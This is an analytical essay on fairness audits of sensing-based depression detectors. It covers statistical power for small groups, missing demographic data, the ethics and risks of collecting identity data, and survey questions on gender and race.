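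Small groups also tend to produce the most extreme results. In KAISEN's data, combinations of race and insurance had the largest gaps, averaging 70 points. The smallest of these groups had about three people with the condition, and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which is larger than any gap can be. The paper rightly does not present those gaps as findings.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a group is too small for its results to be informative. It compares how often a model gives each group an unfavourable prediction. If the rate is 30% in the whole population, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable predictions to count as disadvantaged. If the rate is 50%, the group needs nine. If it is 90%, no group smaller than 35 can count as disadvantaged, even if every member gets an unfavourable prediction.

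Some fairness measures deal with small groups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 20-point gap for 9.1% of participants becomes 1.8 points. This reduces false alarms, but I would not count it as a remedy because it treats harm to a small group as a small harm.

### Finding more people

Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. In the running example, it cuts the total from 1,460 participants to about 450, but raises the number of disabled participants, who are the hardest to find, from 133 to 235. A study with 150 disabled students and about 565 others would have the same power and may be more realistic.

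Besides costing money, targeted recruitment complicates sampling and analysis. Researchers must identify disabled students before enrolling them in the study, perhaps through a campus disability office, and students who have registered with that office may differ from disabled students who have not. Researchers must also reweight the sample before reporting overall accuracy, because disabled students would make up a much larger share of it than of the campus.

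Pooling years takes less work when the data already exist. The four GLOBEM years together have 64 records from disabled students, about 26 of them presumably from depressed students. If each record came from a different person, a pooled audit would have about a 50% chance of detecting the 20-point gap. But if disabled students returned in later years as often as other students did, the 64 records represent about 45 people, and the chance falls below 40%.

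Pooling also assumes that the years are comparable. If the detector worked better for disabled students than for others in 2019 but worse in 2020, the average could show no gap. The labels changed too, because the first year used a substitute for the weekly questionnaire of the later years.

Data from people outside the audit sample can help an audit judge smaller groups. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) supplemented its audit of a COVID-19 risk model with data from 8,449 other patients in the same health system who lacked a matching positive test and risk score. Only 1% of them, about 84 people, were American Indian or Alaska Native. The added data let the study use finer racial groups, but it still could not divide patients by both race and Hispanic ethnicity.

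### Getting more from the people already there

Merging categories gives larger groups, but the audit can then miss differences within them. Suppose a detector misses 50% of depressed people with one kind of disability, 10% of those with another, and 30% of everyone else who is depressed. If the two disability groups are equally large, their merged rate is also 30%, and the audit finds no disparity. Herlihy and colleagues warn that a catch-all category such as "other" can combine groups with little in common.

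Merging groups can do less harm in training than in testing. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models with "Asian Pacific Islander" as one category or split into several, then measured gaps between the most detailed groups. The most detailed training labels did not always produce the smallest gaps. A developer can therefore reasonably train on broad categories, provided the audit still checks the narrow ones.

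Multilevel models estimate each group's error rate partly from its own members and partly from related groups, relying more on the related groups when a group is small. An estimate for disabled immigrants would also use data from other disabled students and other immigrants. Herlihy and colleagues used a regression method based on the same idea. For groups of 25 or fewer, its estimates were much more accurate than those made separately for each group.

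The uncertainty shrank far less. Their confidence intervals were at most 20% narrower than standard ones, which is about what an auditor would gain from having 56% more people, or eight depressed students instead of five. In their tests, the Bayesian method from *Model-based metrics* (2021) gave even narrower intervals, but these contained the true value much less often than they should have. Borrowing information from other groups also pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If a detector fails disabled immigrants for a reason that affects neither other immigrants nor other disabled people, the estimates may hide that failure.

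Auditors can report intervals without recruiting more participants or making such assumptions. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) provides methods for bounding each group's gap from a target, including for groups defined by attributes that the model never uses. Many audits will then be inconclusive, which pass-or-fail verdicts hide. *Same Model, Different People* reran models under different numerical settings and checked which verdicts changed. Six of the 17 verdicts whose intervals included the pass mark changed, while none of the 43 whose intervals excluded it did.

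*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing their size, raw gap, interval and minimum detectable gap. If an auditor still suspects harm, the paper advises switching to another kind of evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the attribute could affect them.

When a sensing study includes only a few people from a group, interviews with them could provide much of the evidence for an audit. A wheelchair user can explain that her step count doesn't reflect her mood, and the auditor can then check whether the mood detector relies on steps. Five interviews might expose a flaw that no significance test on five people could detect. However, they cannot show how common the flaw is, and they take time from people whom researchers may already approach too often. Quoting one of five disabled participants also risks revealing who she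 is.

### When participants bring their own devices

Many large studies save money by recruiting people who already own a phone or watch. Cho, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic Imbalances Resulting From the Bring-Your-Own-Device Study Design*, examined 15 such studies. Four reported no data on race or ethnicity, and none of the other 11 matched the US population. Cho, Yi and colleagues did not search systematically, so they may have missed better examples.

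In All of Us, a health research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health, more than 80% of participants came from groups that medical research had underrepresented. But among those who shared data from their own Fitbits, 70% were White, 4% Black and 3% Asian. Under the assumptions of the running example, a study needs about 3,200 participants in total to audit a group that makes up 4% of them. It would need about 1,060 if the group made up 13%, roughly the Black share of the US population.

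A large dataset can include enough people from a small group to audit. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (2026) counts 52,860 All of Us participants with a Fitbit record, only 8.34% of the total. If 4% of them were Black, that would still be about 2,100 people, enough for many audits. But they would all own Fitbits, and *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (2026) notes that wearable owners are disproportionately White people with more education and higher incomes. An audit of owners could be very precise and still be a poor guide to how a system works for a Black student who gets her first watch from the university.

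Handing out devices helps but costs money. Cho and colleagues applied for nearly 30 grants for CovIdentify, their study of COVID-19 detection. They bought 65 devices, received 300 as a donation and gave away 250 at community events. The giveaways, translated materials and local outreach together raised the representation of Black participants by 250% and of Hispanic participants by 49% within four months. Both increases were from a low base, and everyone still needed a smartphone to take part.

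### When people decline to answer

Some participants will join a study but not answer questions about their identity. In GLOBEM, 13 of the 705 records have no answer on family migration, and eight of those are from 2019. Xu and colleagues don't give the same count for disability, so a reader can't tell how many students declined to answer that question.

People who decline to answer may be the ones the audit is meant to protect. A student without legal status has more to lose by answering than a citizen. Suppose that half of the depressed disabled students conceal their disability, and that the detector misses 70% of them but only 30% of those who disclose it. The true miss rate for depressed disabled students is 50%, but the audit will report 30%, the same as for everyone else. The audit can also overstate the miss rate if people whom technology has served badly are more willing to answer.

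Recording a blank as "not disabled" makes this worse, because it counts the concealed errors in the comparison group. Anterior's audit keeps missing values as a separate "Unknown" category in its adjusted analysis, then repeats the analysis without those cases. That is a sensible start, but neither analysis shows which group the people with missing values belong to.

When some people decline to say whether they belong to a group, an auditor can still calculate a range for the group's error rate, because she knows whether the model was right about them. Suppose the model missed two of five depressed students who reported a disability, and two of three who skipped the question. The miss rate among those who reported a disability is 40%. The true rate among all the disabled students could be as low as 33%, if the only disabled student who skipped the question is the one the model detected, or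 as high as 57%, if only the two it missed are disabled. An audit should publish that range along with the usual sampling uncertainty, the number of people who declined each question, and the error rate among them.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes similar disclosures, including whether some groups lose more labels than others. His experiments hid race and sex from methods for reducing bias but kept them for evaluation, so the results cannot show how far refusals distort a measured gap. He also describes New York City's rules for audits of hiring software, which require a count of people whose category is unknown but let auditors exclude categories below 2% of the data. A percentage is a poor cut-off because 2% is only four people in a study of 200, but 2,000 in a dataset of 100,000, which is plenty for a useful audit.

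### When the sample cannot answer the question

When a sample contains too few members of a group to audit, asking participants whether they belong to it exposes them to risk without the benefit that justified asking. If a study of 200 students records disability for a fairness audit, around 18 people will disclose one. Their answers could leak or identify them, and the audit will almost certainly be inconclusive. Any noise that the researchers add to protect privacy makes a conclusion even less likely. Researchers can and should work out whether a group will be large enough before they write the questionnaire.

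The best argument for collecting disability data in small studies is that the samples can be pooled later. If every small study leaves out disability, no one will ever have enough disabled participants to test whether detectors work for them. I think this is right, but it justifies less than researchers may hope. At GLOBEM's average of 16 disabled participants a year, reaching 133 would take eight or nine such studies with no repeat participants. The studies would need compatible definitions of disability, comparable sensors and labels, and permission to combine their records. Researchers would also have to keep those records longer and share them more widely, which increases the risk to participants.

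A small study therefore has good reason to collect demographic data if it has partners, a shared question and consent to pool the answers. Without these, the hope that someone will one day combine the data is a weak reason to ask 18 people to disclose a disability.

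## Should researchers collect identity data for audits at all?

Even when a sample is large enough to make participants' answers useful, researchers still have to decide whether to ask for identity data. Supporters argue that researchers cannot detect unequal errors without knowing who belongs to which group, that the errors they miss fall on people who are already disadvantaged, and that whoever builds a system has a duty to those people to check for such errors. Critics reply that collecting identity data exposes the same people to new harms, some of which would remain even if nobody leaked or stole the data.

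### Errors that nobody can see

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about testing systems for bias. Almost all said that getting demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had data on gender and age. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One said that her organisation gave priority to gender because "we can do something about that". Sensing researchers also tend to give priority to gender.

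Some unequal errors come to light without an audit. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a common cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report egregious discrimination, and the company patches the system. This cycle works badly for a depression detector, because a student whom the detector misses hears nothing and so has no reason to complain. Group labels therefore matter more for a depression detector than for a system whose users can see its failures.

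It is much less clear whether the labels lead to fairer treatment. In *Awareness in Practice*, Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) compare American industries with different rules on collecting such data. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex. The law largely bars other consumer lenders from doing so, because regulators feared that lenders would use the data to discriminate. Advocates of lifting the ban replied that mortgage lenders had not used it that way.

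Enforcement is less accurate without identity data. In 2013 regulators found that Ally Financial, a car-loan company, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. They had to use surnames and addresses to guess which borrowers were minorities, and some White customers received compensation by mistake. Mortgage lending to minority communities did rise after lenders began reporting race, but Bogen and colleagues cannot tell whether the reporting caused the rise or merely documented it. They concede that their employment and healthcare cases do not establish causation either. There is good evidence that auditors need identity data to find many disparities, but not much that finding them is enough to reduce them.

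### Who bears the errors, and who owes the check

Different audits have found different groups worse off, so researchers cannot assume that unseen errors fall on disadvantaged people. It is more defensible to say that the same error does more harm to someone with fewer alternatives, such as a first-generation student who is less likely to seek care without prompting. This is a reason to audit the groups that mistakes would harm most, rather than collect every attribute a questionnaire could include.

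When a university runs a detector on its own students, the duty to test it for fairness is hard to dispute. But a duty to test a system does not give anyone a right to other people's identity data. A developer who cannot test a system without endangering participants can meet the duty by not releasing it, or by stating plainly which groups it has not been tested on.

Researchers exploring an early idea have a weaker duty because nobody depends on their model yet, but others may build on their work. In *An Ethics and Social-Justice Approach to Collecting and Using Demographic Data*, Call, Eckstrand and colleagues (2023) argue that even basic psychological research should describe its participants, so that later researchers can judge where the findings apply. They cite a review of 125 studies published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2019 and 2020, of which 57% omitted race and ethnicity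 and 99% omitted sexual orientation. This is a good argument for publishing totals, but a team can do that without an audit dataset. For example, it can count its disabled participants with an anonymous form that it never links to anyone's phone records.

### Harm to the people who answer

Andrus and Villeneuve want organisations to confront the risks of identity data before collecting it, though they do not argue that organisations should never collect it. The first risk is that anyone who obtains participants' answers can use them to discriminate, and some immigrants could be detained as a result. Removing names offers limited protection, particularly in a sensing study, where a participant's answers may be stored with weeks of location data that show where she sleeps and which clinic she visits.

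Exposing people's data in one place can also make them warier elsewhere. Users of the dating app Grindr became far less willing to display their HIV status after learning that the company had shared it with analytics firms. A careless study could likewise leave fewer people willing to answer the next audit's questions.

Misclassification is a different kind of harm. The race a person identifies with can differ from the box they tick and from the race strangers perceive, and an audit that records the wrong one may miss a disparity. For example, a pulse oximeter's errors depend on skin tone, which racial categories indicate only roughly. Being forced into an ill-fitting category can also be hurtful in itself. But better questions would considerably reduce these problems, and misclassification matters less in an audit than in a product that treats people according to their category. Andrus and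 Villeneuve accept that one such risk, that people change their behaviour to fit or escape a label, is less pressing when the data are used only to assess unequal outcomes.

Organisations also find new uses for data they already hold. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool trained partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and choose suitable programmes for them. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it when deciding whom to send home during the pandemic. Sending prisoners home may have been humane, but nobody had designed the tool or gathered its data for that decision. A few practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues doubted that their own companies would use fairness data only for fairness work. One auditor suggested enforceable public commitments to that limit. Researchers could make similar commitments, but a strict limit on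 reuse would prevent them from pooling small samples later, unless participants had agreed to pooling from the start.

### Does consent answer these objections?

Participants can weigh these risks for themselves, and it would be patronising to assume they would rather not be asked. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 European job seekers about sharing sensitive data to test hiring software. Respondents put privacy risks first when asked directly what mattered to them, but the fairness goal and the payment mattered more when they chose between concrete schemes. They trusted research centres more than companies. They were also more willing to share data with schemes that asked for more of it, and the researchers suggest this may be because they felt they were contributing more.

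These choices were about hypothetical schemes, so people could behave differently in real ones. The influence of payment is also a little worrying, because someone short of money may accept a risk that a richer person would refuse.

Consent does not settle who bears the risks and who benefits. *Can AI be Consentful? (2025)* argues that the people who bear the privacy risks of AI training data differ systematically from those who benefit. Audits create a similar divide. If a disabled student discloses her disability this year, the benefit goes to future users of a better app, which she may never own. She can reasonably volunteer for that, as people do for medical trials. But her disclosure helps no one if the researchers never use it, and nobody should penalise her for refusing.

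### Harm to people who never took part

Participants can accept risks only for themselves. Someone could use sensing data paired with identity data to train a model that predicts disability or immigrant background from phone records, then apply it to people who never consented. Deleting names would not prevent this, because a model can learn the pattern without them. The risk is smaller for attributes that probably leave little trace in sensor data, such as parents' education. Researchers can reduce the risk by not releasing the paired records, but this makes it harder for others to check their work.

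Andrus and Villeneuve warn more broadly that fairness could become a pretext for more surveillance of groups that institutions already watch closely. In sensing, a developer might respond to a high error rate among immigrant students by tracking more of them for longer. That could be the right technical response, but the students might not welcome it. The error rate doesn't show whether they want a more accurate detector, so developers would need to ask them.

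Published findings can also misrepresent a group. Call and colleagues criticise "deficit" research, which describes minorities mainly by their problems and leaves out the conditions they live in. An audit is less prone to this than a study comparing groups' depression rates, because it measures a system's mistakes. But the same dataset supports both kinds of study, and researchers who collected immigrant background for an audit will be tempted to publish the depression rates too.

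The last of these group harms comes from the power of whoever holds the data to choose which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap to tolerate. Andrus and Villeneuve point to insurers, who used statistics to establish "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk, and so to justify charging some groups more. The developer of a depression detector could similarly choose flagging the same share of each group as its standard, and pass a model that misses most of the depressed people in one group. Tomar warns that anyone who reports only the gap between groups can present a change as an improvement when it has made the system worse for everyone. Publishing every group's error rates would let outsiders apply their own standards, but they still could not compare groups by an attribute that the developer never recorded.

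### When the system should not exist

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that deploying some systems may be a greater harm than the systems' biases. In those cases, collecting demographic data does more harm than good, because it directs attention to biases that look fixable. Suppose a university wants to monitor every student's phone for signs of depression. Many people would object even if the detector were equally accurate for everyone, and a favourable audit would make the programme easier to defend.

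Supporters of audits can reply that bad results help to stop bad systems. But bad results help only if somebody is willing to stop those systems, and this reply doesn't address objectionable systems that pass their audits.

It is better to settle whether a use is acceptable before auditing it for fairness. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes first excluding uses that violate minimum rights, then comparing the remaining options on performance and other criteria. The proposal is conceptual and untested, and people will disagree about which rights count, but the order is sensible because it prevents a small gap between groups from counting as an argument for mass monitoring.

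Researchers can also check whether a system works at all before they ask for sensitive information. Most of the depression detectors in the campus audit barely beat guessing, which was enough to reject them without knowing any student's immigration status. They could test a model on the first weeks of data and send out the identity questionnaire only if the results were promising. But some participants, perhaps including the most depressed, would have left the study by then.

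### Collecting no more than necessary

Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Some places require it by law, but the moral reason for it is that unneeded data puts people at risk without any benefit. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) adopt it as a design principle for measuring racial fairness at LinkedIn. They note that the risks grow with the amount of data and the time it is kept, and are greatest for the people whom the measurement should protect.

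In practice the principle often stops audits. Several practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that requests for data had failed because coworkers questioned whether the data were necessary. Bias testing is partly exploratory, so practitioners can rarely prove beforehand that they will find something.

Leaving out identity questions is a poor use of the principle that researchers should collect only the data they need. What they need depends on the purpose, and a health app meant to work for everyone has to be tested on everyone. It is also odd for a study to record participants' movements all day and then omit a question about disability to protect their privacy. The location data does make the disability answer more dangerous, but that may be a reason to collect less location data instead.

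Data minimisation is more useful for deciding how an audit should collect identity data than whether it should. An auditor who compares error rates does not need the sensor data. She can also ask only a sample of users about their identity, and leave out attributes she does not plan to analyse.

### What better security would change

Andrus and Villeneuve judge that privacy technology can protect people from discrimination based on revealed attributes and from some misuse and surveillance. Even if it guaranteed that nobody would ever see an individual's answers, it would not address misrepresentation or people's loss of control over how others define and use their identities. The table applies this distinction to the objections above.

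| Objection | Would perfect secrecy meet it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns a participant's identity and discriminates | Yes | Participants' trust that the secrecy is real |
| The holder finds a new use for the answers | Partly | Binding limits on permitted uses |
| Others train models to guess strangers' identities | Partly | Limits on which models anyone may train |
| The categories do not fit the people | No | Better questions and a chance to correct answers |
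| The developer chooses a convenient definition of fairness | No | Outside influence over the measures and groups |
| The audit legitimises a harmful system | No | A prior decision on whether to deploy it |

Stronger security could even make the last problem worse, because a university can more easily approve an audit that poses no privacy risk. Andrus and colleagues point out that an independent body given the data would still have to decide which groups matter and what to do about a gap, and might leave both questions unanswered.

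### Auditing without asking

Bogen (2024) wrote *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* as a guide for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. Bogen argues that missing demographic data should be neither an "insurmountable barrier" to testing a system nor a blanket excuse for collecting more. The guide lists several other methods, which vary in their usefulness for sensing.

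Researchers could use existing records instead of collecting identity data themselves. American universities already gather demographic data when students apply or enrol, so a researcher could link those records to a sensing study. This spares participants a questionnaire, but they gave the information for another purpose, so the researcher should still ask permission. Researchers could also guess people's identities without asking them. The main moral problem with this is that people have no chance to refuse or to correct a mistake.

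Cohort discovery looks for clusters of people with unusually bad results without using demographic groups. It might show that a depression detector fails people who are active at night. The developer could then fix the problem for night-shift workers without asking anyone about their parents' education. But without that information, the method cannot show whether first-generation students get worse predictions overall, and it may miss a failure spread thinly across many clusters.

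Artificial data are less promising, because a researcher would need real phone records from disabled students to simulate such records realistically. Careful reasoning about the system may achieve more. One practitioner in Andrus and colleagues' study worked with experts and a client's employees to diagram how discrimination could arise, and used the diagrams to warn the client about possible biases without seeing any of its data.

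All of these methods intrude less on privacy than a questionnaire, and researchers should usually try some of them first. Researchers can use them to learn that something is wrong, and sometimes why. But none of them can give a reliable false negative rate for immigrant students without information on who is an immigrant, and a university deciding whether to use the detector would want that figure.

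### Letting communities govern the data

Security cannot resolve several of the objections, because they concern who makes decisions about the data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour giving control to the people the data describes. Members of a data cooperative pool their data and govern it together, while a data trust has an independent trustee manage it for them. Both arrangements could let members choose the categories, the permitted uses and the definition of fairness. Andrus and Villeneuve's best example is Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Some tribes that ran their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by fraction of ancestry.

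The paper acknowledges that payments could induce poorer people to give up more privacy, and that members' data can still reveal things about people outside the group. Companies will probably not cooperate unless someone compels them. Representation is also difficult. A tribe may have a government, and many disabled people have organisations that campaign for them, but a university's first-generation students may have no body that can claim to speak for them all.

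Involving a community can improve an audit as well as make it more legitimate. Bogen cites Microsoft research in which disabled people were open to sharing data if it would help disability communities, and were most comfortable when disability organisations helped collect it. Researchers running a single sensing study can hardly set up a cooperative, but they could pay a small panel of students and let them remove questions. The panel would have little power if it could only comment on the wording. Call and colleagues recommend asking communities whether a research question is worth pursuing before asking how to word the questionnaire.

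### Conditions for asking

Researchers could take a middle position between routine collection and none, asking about an attribute only when they have a stated hypothesis, enough participants and a commitment to act on the result.

The reasons for requiring a hypothesis are partly statistical. Call and colleagues warn that unplanned comparisons between groups increase the risk of false positives, which can reinforce prejudices or divert attention from real inequities. They suggest that researchers register their plans for demographic data before collecting any. Applying this too strictly would rule out useful discoveries. One healthcare organisation in Andrus and colleagues' study had a model that predicted worse sepsis outcomes for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language materials about the infection, which they could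 address without altering the model. Requiring a precise prediction might have excluded the language question. Researchers should need only a plausible reason why an attribute could affect the sensor, the behaviour or the consequences of an error, and they should label unplanned findings as exploratory.

A company should commit to acting on an audit's findings before it releases a system, not only before it collects identity data. Andrus and colleagues advise organisations to set a clear goal, and a plan for empowering the teams involved, before they collect anything. But their interviewees also described companies that avoided looking for bias because finding it without a plan to fix it could create legal liability. If the commitment were required only for data collection, a company could avoid the audit by refusing to commit, and still release the system.

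Academic researchers often cannot repair a product, but they can promise to publish error rates for each group, tell participants what they found, and withhold a model if the gap in error rates between groups exceeds a limit set in advance.

These conditions can justify one question and rule out another in the same study. Suppose that 40% of students at a university are first-generation and 9.1% are disabled. On the assumptions used earlier, a study of about 480 students would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in false negative rates for first-generation students, while the same test for disabled students would need about 1,460 students. First-generation status is also relatively safe to disclose, and there is good reason to study it, given the harm a missed case can do. The researchers could reasonably ask about parents' education and leave out disability unless they had partners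 to pool the answers with. A question about legal immigration status would need a much stronger justification, however many students took part, because a leak could force someone to leave the country.

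## How should a sensing study ask about gender and race?

Researchers should base their questions about gender and race on why a system might fail for some people. A blood-oxygen sensor may err because of skin pigment, a voice-based test because of pitch, and a depression model because people lead different lives. One tick-box can't capture all of these, and a study that records the wrong variable can miss a large difference in accuracy between groups.

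Yfantidou and colleagues cite earlier research that linked errors in pulse oximeters to race, in optical heart-rate sensors to weight, and in tests that diagnose illness from sound to sex. Race and sex are mostly stand-ins here for physical traits that affect the sensor's readings. Researchers can often measure those traits directly, which may be less intrusive.

| Possible cause of error | Example | What to record | How well identity data would serve |
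|---|---|---|---|
| Skin pigment absorbs light | Blood oxygen from a watch | Skin tone near the sensor | Race is a rough stand-in |
| Voice pitch | Diagnosing illness from speech | Pitch, from the recording | Sex assigned at birth is a rough stand-in |
| Body size or strap fit | Heart rate from a wristband | Height, weight, wrist size | Poorly |
| Hormonal cycles | Predicting fertility from temperature | Menstruation and hormone use | Sex assigned at birth ignores menopause and contraception |
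| Different daily lives | Depression from movement and phone use | Current gender and self-described race, plus working hours or caring duties | Well |
| Treatment by other people | Staff deciding which flagged students to call | The gender and race that others perceive | Self-description may differ |

Researchers often don't know in advance what causes a gap in errors, so it helps to record both gender or race and the physical traits that might explain the gap. Suppose a wristband's heart-rate errors are larger for women. If the gap disappears among men and women with equally thick wrists, the strap is probably the cause. Otherwise, the researchers have to look for another explanation.

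### Sex, gender and the body

Sex assigned at birth is what an official wrote on a birth certificate. Gender identity is a person's own understanding of their gender. Physical sex traits include anatomy, hormones and chromosomes. The three usually match, but an auditor needs to know which one is being used. A transgender man who has taken testosterone for years may have a deep voice and live as other men do. An auditor who relied on his sex assigned at birth would misjudge his vocal pitch and his daily routine.

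The most thoroughly tested way to ask comes from the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote it at the request of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The report recommends two questions:

1. "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" The options are female and male.
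2. "What is your current gender?" The options are female, male, transgender, and "I use a different term" with a space to write it. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents also see Two-Spirit, an Indigenous identity.

People may answer "don't know" or "prefer not to answer" to either question.

Asking both questions identifies transgender people who would not call themselves transgender. Someone who answers "female" for sex assigned at birth and "male" for current gender counts as a transgender man even if he thinks of himself simply as a man. In the 2016 National Crime Victimization Survey, about half the people whom researchers classed as transgender had answered "female" to one question and "male" to the other. A clinic study found nearly twice as many transgender men and women with two questions as with one.

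Few people object to being asked about their gender identity or sexual orientation. In a trial at several Midwestern clinics, 3% of patients were uncomfortable with these questions, the same share as for other questions. In national surveys, about 1% of people skip each gender identity or sexual orientation question, far fewer than skip questions about income. When people retook the General Social Survey after two years, 99.4% gave the same sex assigned at birth and 98.7% gave the same gender.

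These figures are reassuring about the population as a whole, but less so about transgender people, who are a very small part of it. In the 2016 crime survey, 1.3% of respondents left at least one of the two questions unanswered, and only 0.1% were identifiably transgender. Even if many transgender respondents had refused to answer, the overall refusal rate would barely have changed.

A few wrong answers from people who aren't transgender can distort the results for transgender people. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 50 are transgender. If 0.5% of the other 9,950 tick a wrong box, about 50 more people will appear to be transgender, making up half the apparent group. A detector that misses 60% of depressed transgender people and 30% of other depressed people would then seem to miss about 45% of depressed people in the transgender group. The National Academies panel suggests a follow-up question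 that repeats a person's answers on sex assigned at birth and current gender and asks whether they are correct. Surveys usually ask it only when the two answers differ, so the extra burden falls on transgender people, and the panel wants more research on whether that is justified.

### Objections to the two questions

Some transgender people object to giving their sex assigned at birth at all, particularly where someone could link the answer to them. In small interview studies, others said that asking about current gender first would show more respect. But asking about sex assigned at birth second can look like a check on whether the first answer was true. Small experiments found no significant difference in answers between the two orders. Putting both questions on one page may satisfy some critics.

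The answer options also have problems. People can choose only one gender, although "male" and "transgender" can both be true of the same person. The panel left out "non-binary" because it knew of no published test of that option in general surveys of adults. It wanted to separate sex from gender, but kept "female" and "male" as genders because most existing surveys used those words.

Ashley, Brightly-Brown and Rider (2024) argue in *Beyond the trans/cis binary* that sorting everyone into transgender or cisgender (having a gender that matches the sex assigned at birth) excludes some people, including some who are intersex or have detransitioned. They recommend asking people how they describe the relation between their gender and the gender they were assigned at birth. This would describe participants more accurately, but it would divide an already tiny group.

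Most sensing studies include too few transgender people to audit how well a system works for them. In the 2020 General Social Survey, 0.7% of respondents were transgender, which would be three or four people in a study of 500. Student samples may contain more, but probably not enough to estimate a false negative rate. Small studies could therefore reasonably ask only for current gender, add "non-binary" to the options, and measure any relevant physical trait directly. They would ask about sex assigned at birth only if they had partners to pool the answers with, or a physical hypothesis they couldn't test another way.

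This departs from the panel's general advice to ask both questions. But the panel accepts that the birth question may be unsuitable where researchers cannot assure privacy, which is hard to do with weeks of location data. New Zealand's official standard offers an alternative for such settings, which asks for current gender and then whether the person considers themselves transgender. This misses some people. In tests for the census of England and Wales, 5% of respondents skipped a question that used the word "transgender", while 1% skipped one that did not.

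### What US policy has changed since 2025

Executive Order 14168, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, defines sex as an unchangeable classification as male or female. It requires federal agencies to stop requesting gender identity on their forms and bars the use of federal money to promote "gender ideology". Several federal surveys have since dropped their gender identity questions, so researchers who want to compare their participants with the national population may have to rely on older figures.

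The instruction about forms applies to the agencies themselves and does not restrict what universities ask participants in their own studies. The pressure on universities comes through funding. In 2025 the NIH, which had commissioned the two questions, cancelled many grants for research involving gender identity. In June a federal judge ruled that the cancellations were illegal. In August the Supreme Court let the government withhold the money while the case continued, but left in place the part of the ruling against the NIH's underlying guidance.

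The order does not clearly forbid a federally funded team from asking about gender identity, but asking may put the grant at risk. Before recruiting anyone, the team should get the funder's terms for that award in writing. If the terms prohibit the question, another funder could pay for the audit. Recording sex assigned at birth instead and labeling it "gender" would be a poor solution, because it would put transgender participants in the wrong group without telling readers.

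### Why guessing gender is worse than leaving it blank

Software that infers gender from people's appearance is a poor substitute for missing gender data. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed research on such software and found that nearly all the papers treated gender as binary, and most treated it as fixed and visible in the body. A classifier with two possible outputs is wrong about every non-binary person, however accurate it is overall. It is also likely to be wrong about many transgender people, whom an audit may be trying to protect.

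The same problem arises with gender inferred from voice, walking style or heart rate, and it can make an audit circular. Suppose a speech system works badly for women with deep voices. If the auditor guesses gender from pitch, many of those women will be counted as men, and so will the system's errors on their speech. The measured gap between women and men will then shrink or reverse. Leaving the field blank at least lets readers see that the information is missing.

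### The American standard for race and ethnicity

American researchers usually start from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the federal standard set by the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 1997 version had separate questions about Hispanic origin and race. The March 2024 revision combines them into one. People select all that apply from seven categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White.

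The 1997 standard counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, so the new category changes who is in the group that auditors usually compare everyone else with. Suppose that 100 depressed students count as White under the old standard, and 20 of them have Middle Eastern or North African origins. A detector misses 60% of those 20 students and 30% of the other 80, so the miss rate for the whole White group is 36%. This combined rate hides the higher miss rate among Middle Eastern and North African students, and another group with a true miss rate of 36% would appear to be treated the same as White students.

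Combining the questions can also lose information about race. A Black Dominican student had to answer separate questions about Hispanic origin and race under the old format. He can tick both boxes under the new one, but he may tick only "Hispanic or Latino". If he does, an auditor can't tell whether the system's errors for him resemble those for other Black students.

The revision gave agencies until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget extended the deadline by six months, and that December the chief statistician said the administration was reviewing the revision. Researchers should therefore check which version their funder applies and use a questionnaire that works with both. They can offer detailed options, such as Egyptian, Korean or Jamaican, and later group the answers into either version's categories.

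A blank box allows even more detail. Call and colleagues describe a compromise in which participants write their own answers and researchers sort them with a standard coding scheme. This avoids forcing people to choose a label that doesn't fit, which some scholars regard as a form of oppression. But a coder, rather than the participant, then chooses the category and may get it wrong. For an audit, it is probably better to offer detailed checkboxes with room to write, and let participants confirm which group they will be placed in for the analysis.

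### Why categories do not travel

Racial categories reflect a country's history, so the same word can describe different people in different places. In Britain "Asian" usually suggests family roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while many Americans associate it with East Asia. Brazil's census asks about colour or race, and its largest group in 2022 was *parda*, a brown or mixed category with no close American equivalent. A man who ticks *parda* in São Paulo might find that people in Chicago treat him as Black. France's census does not ask about race.

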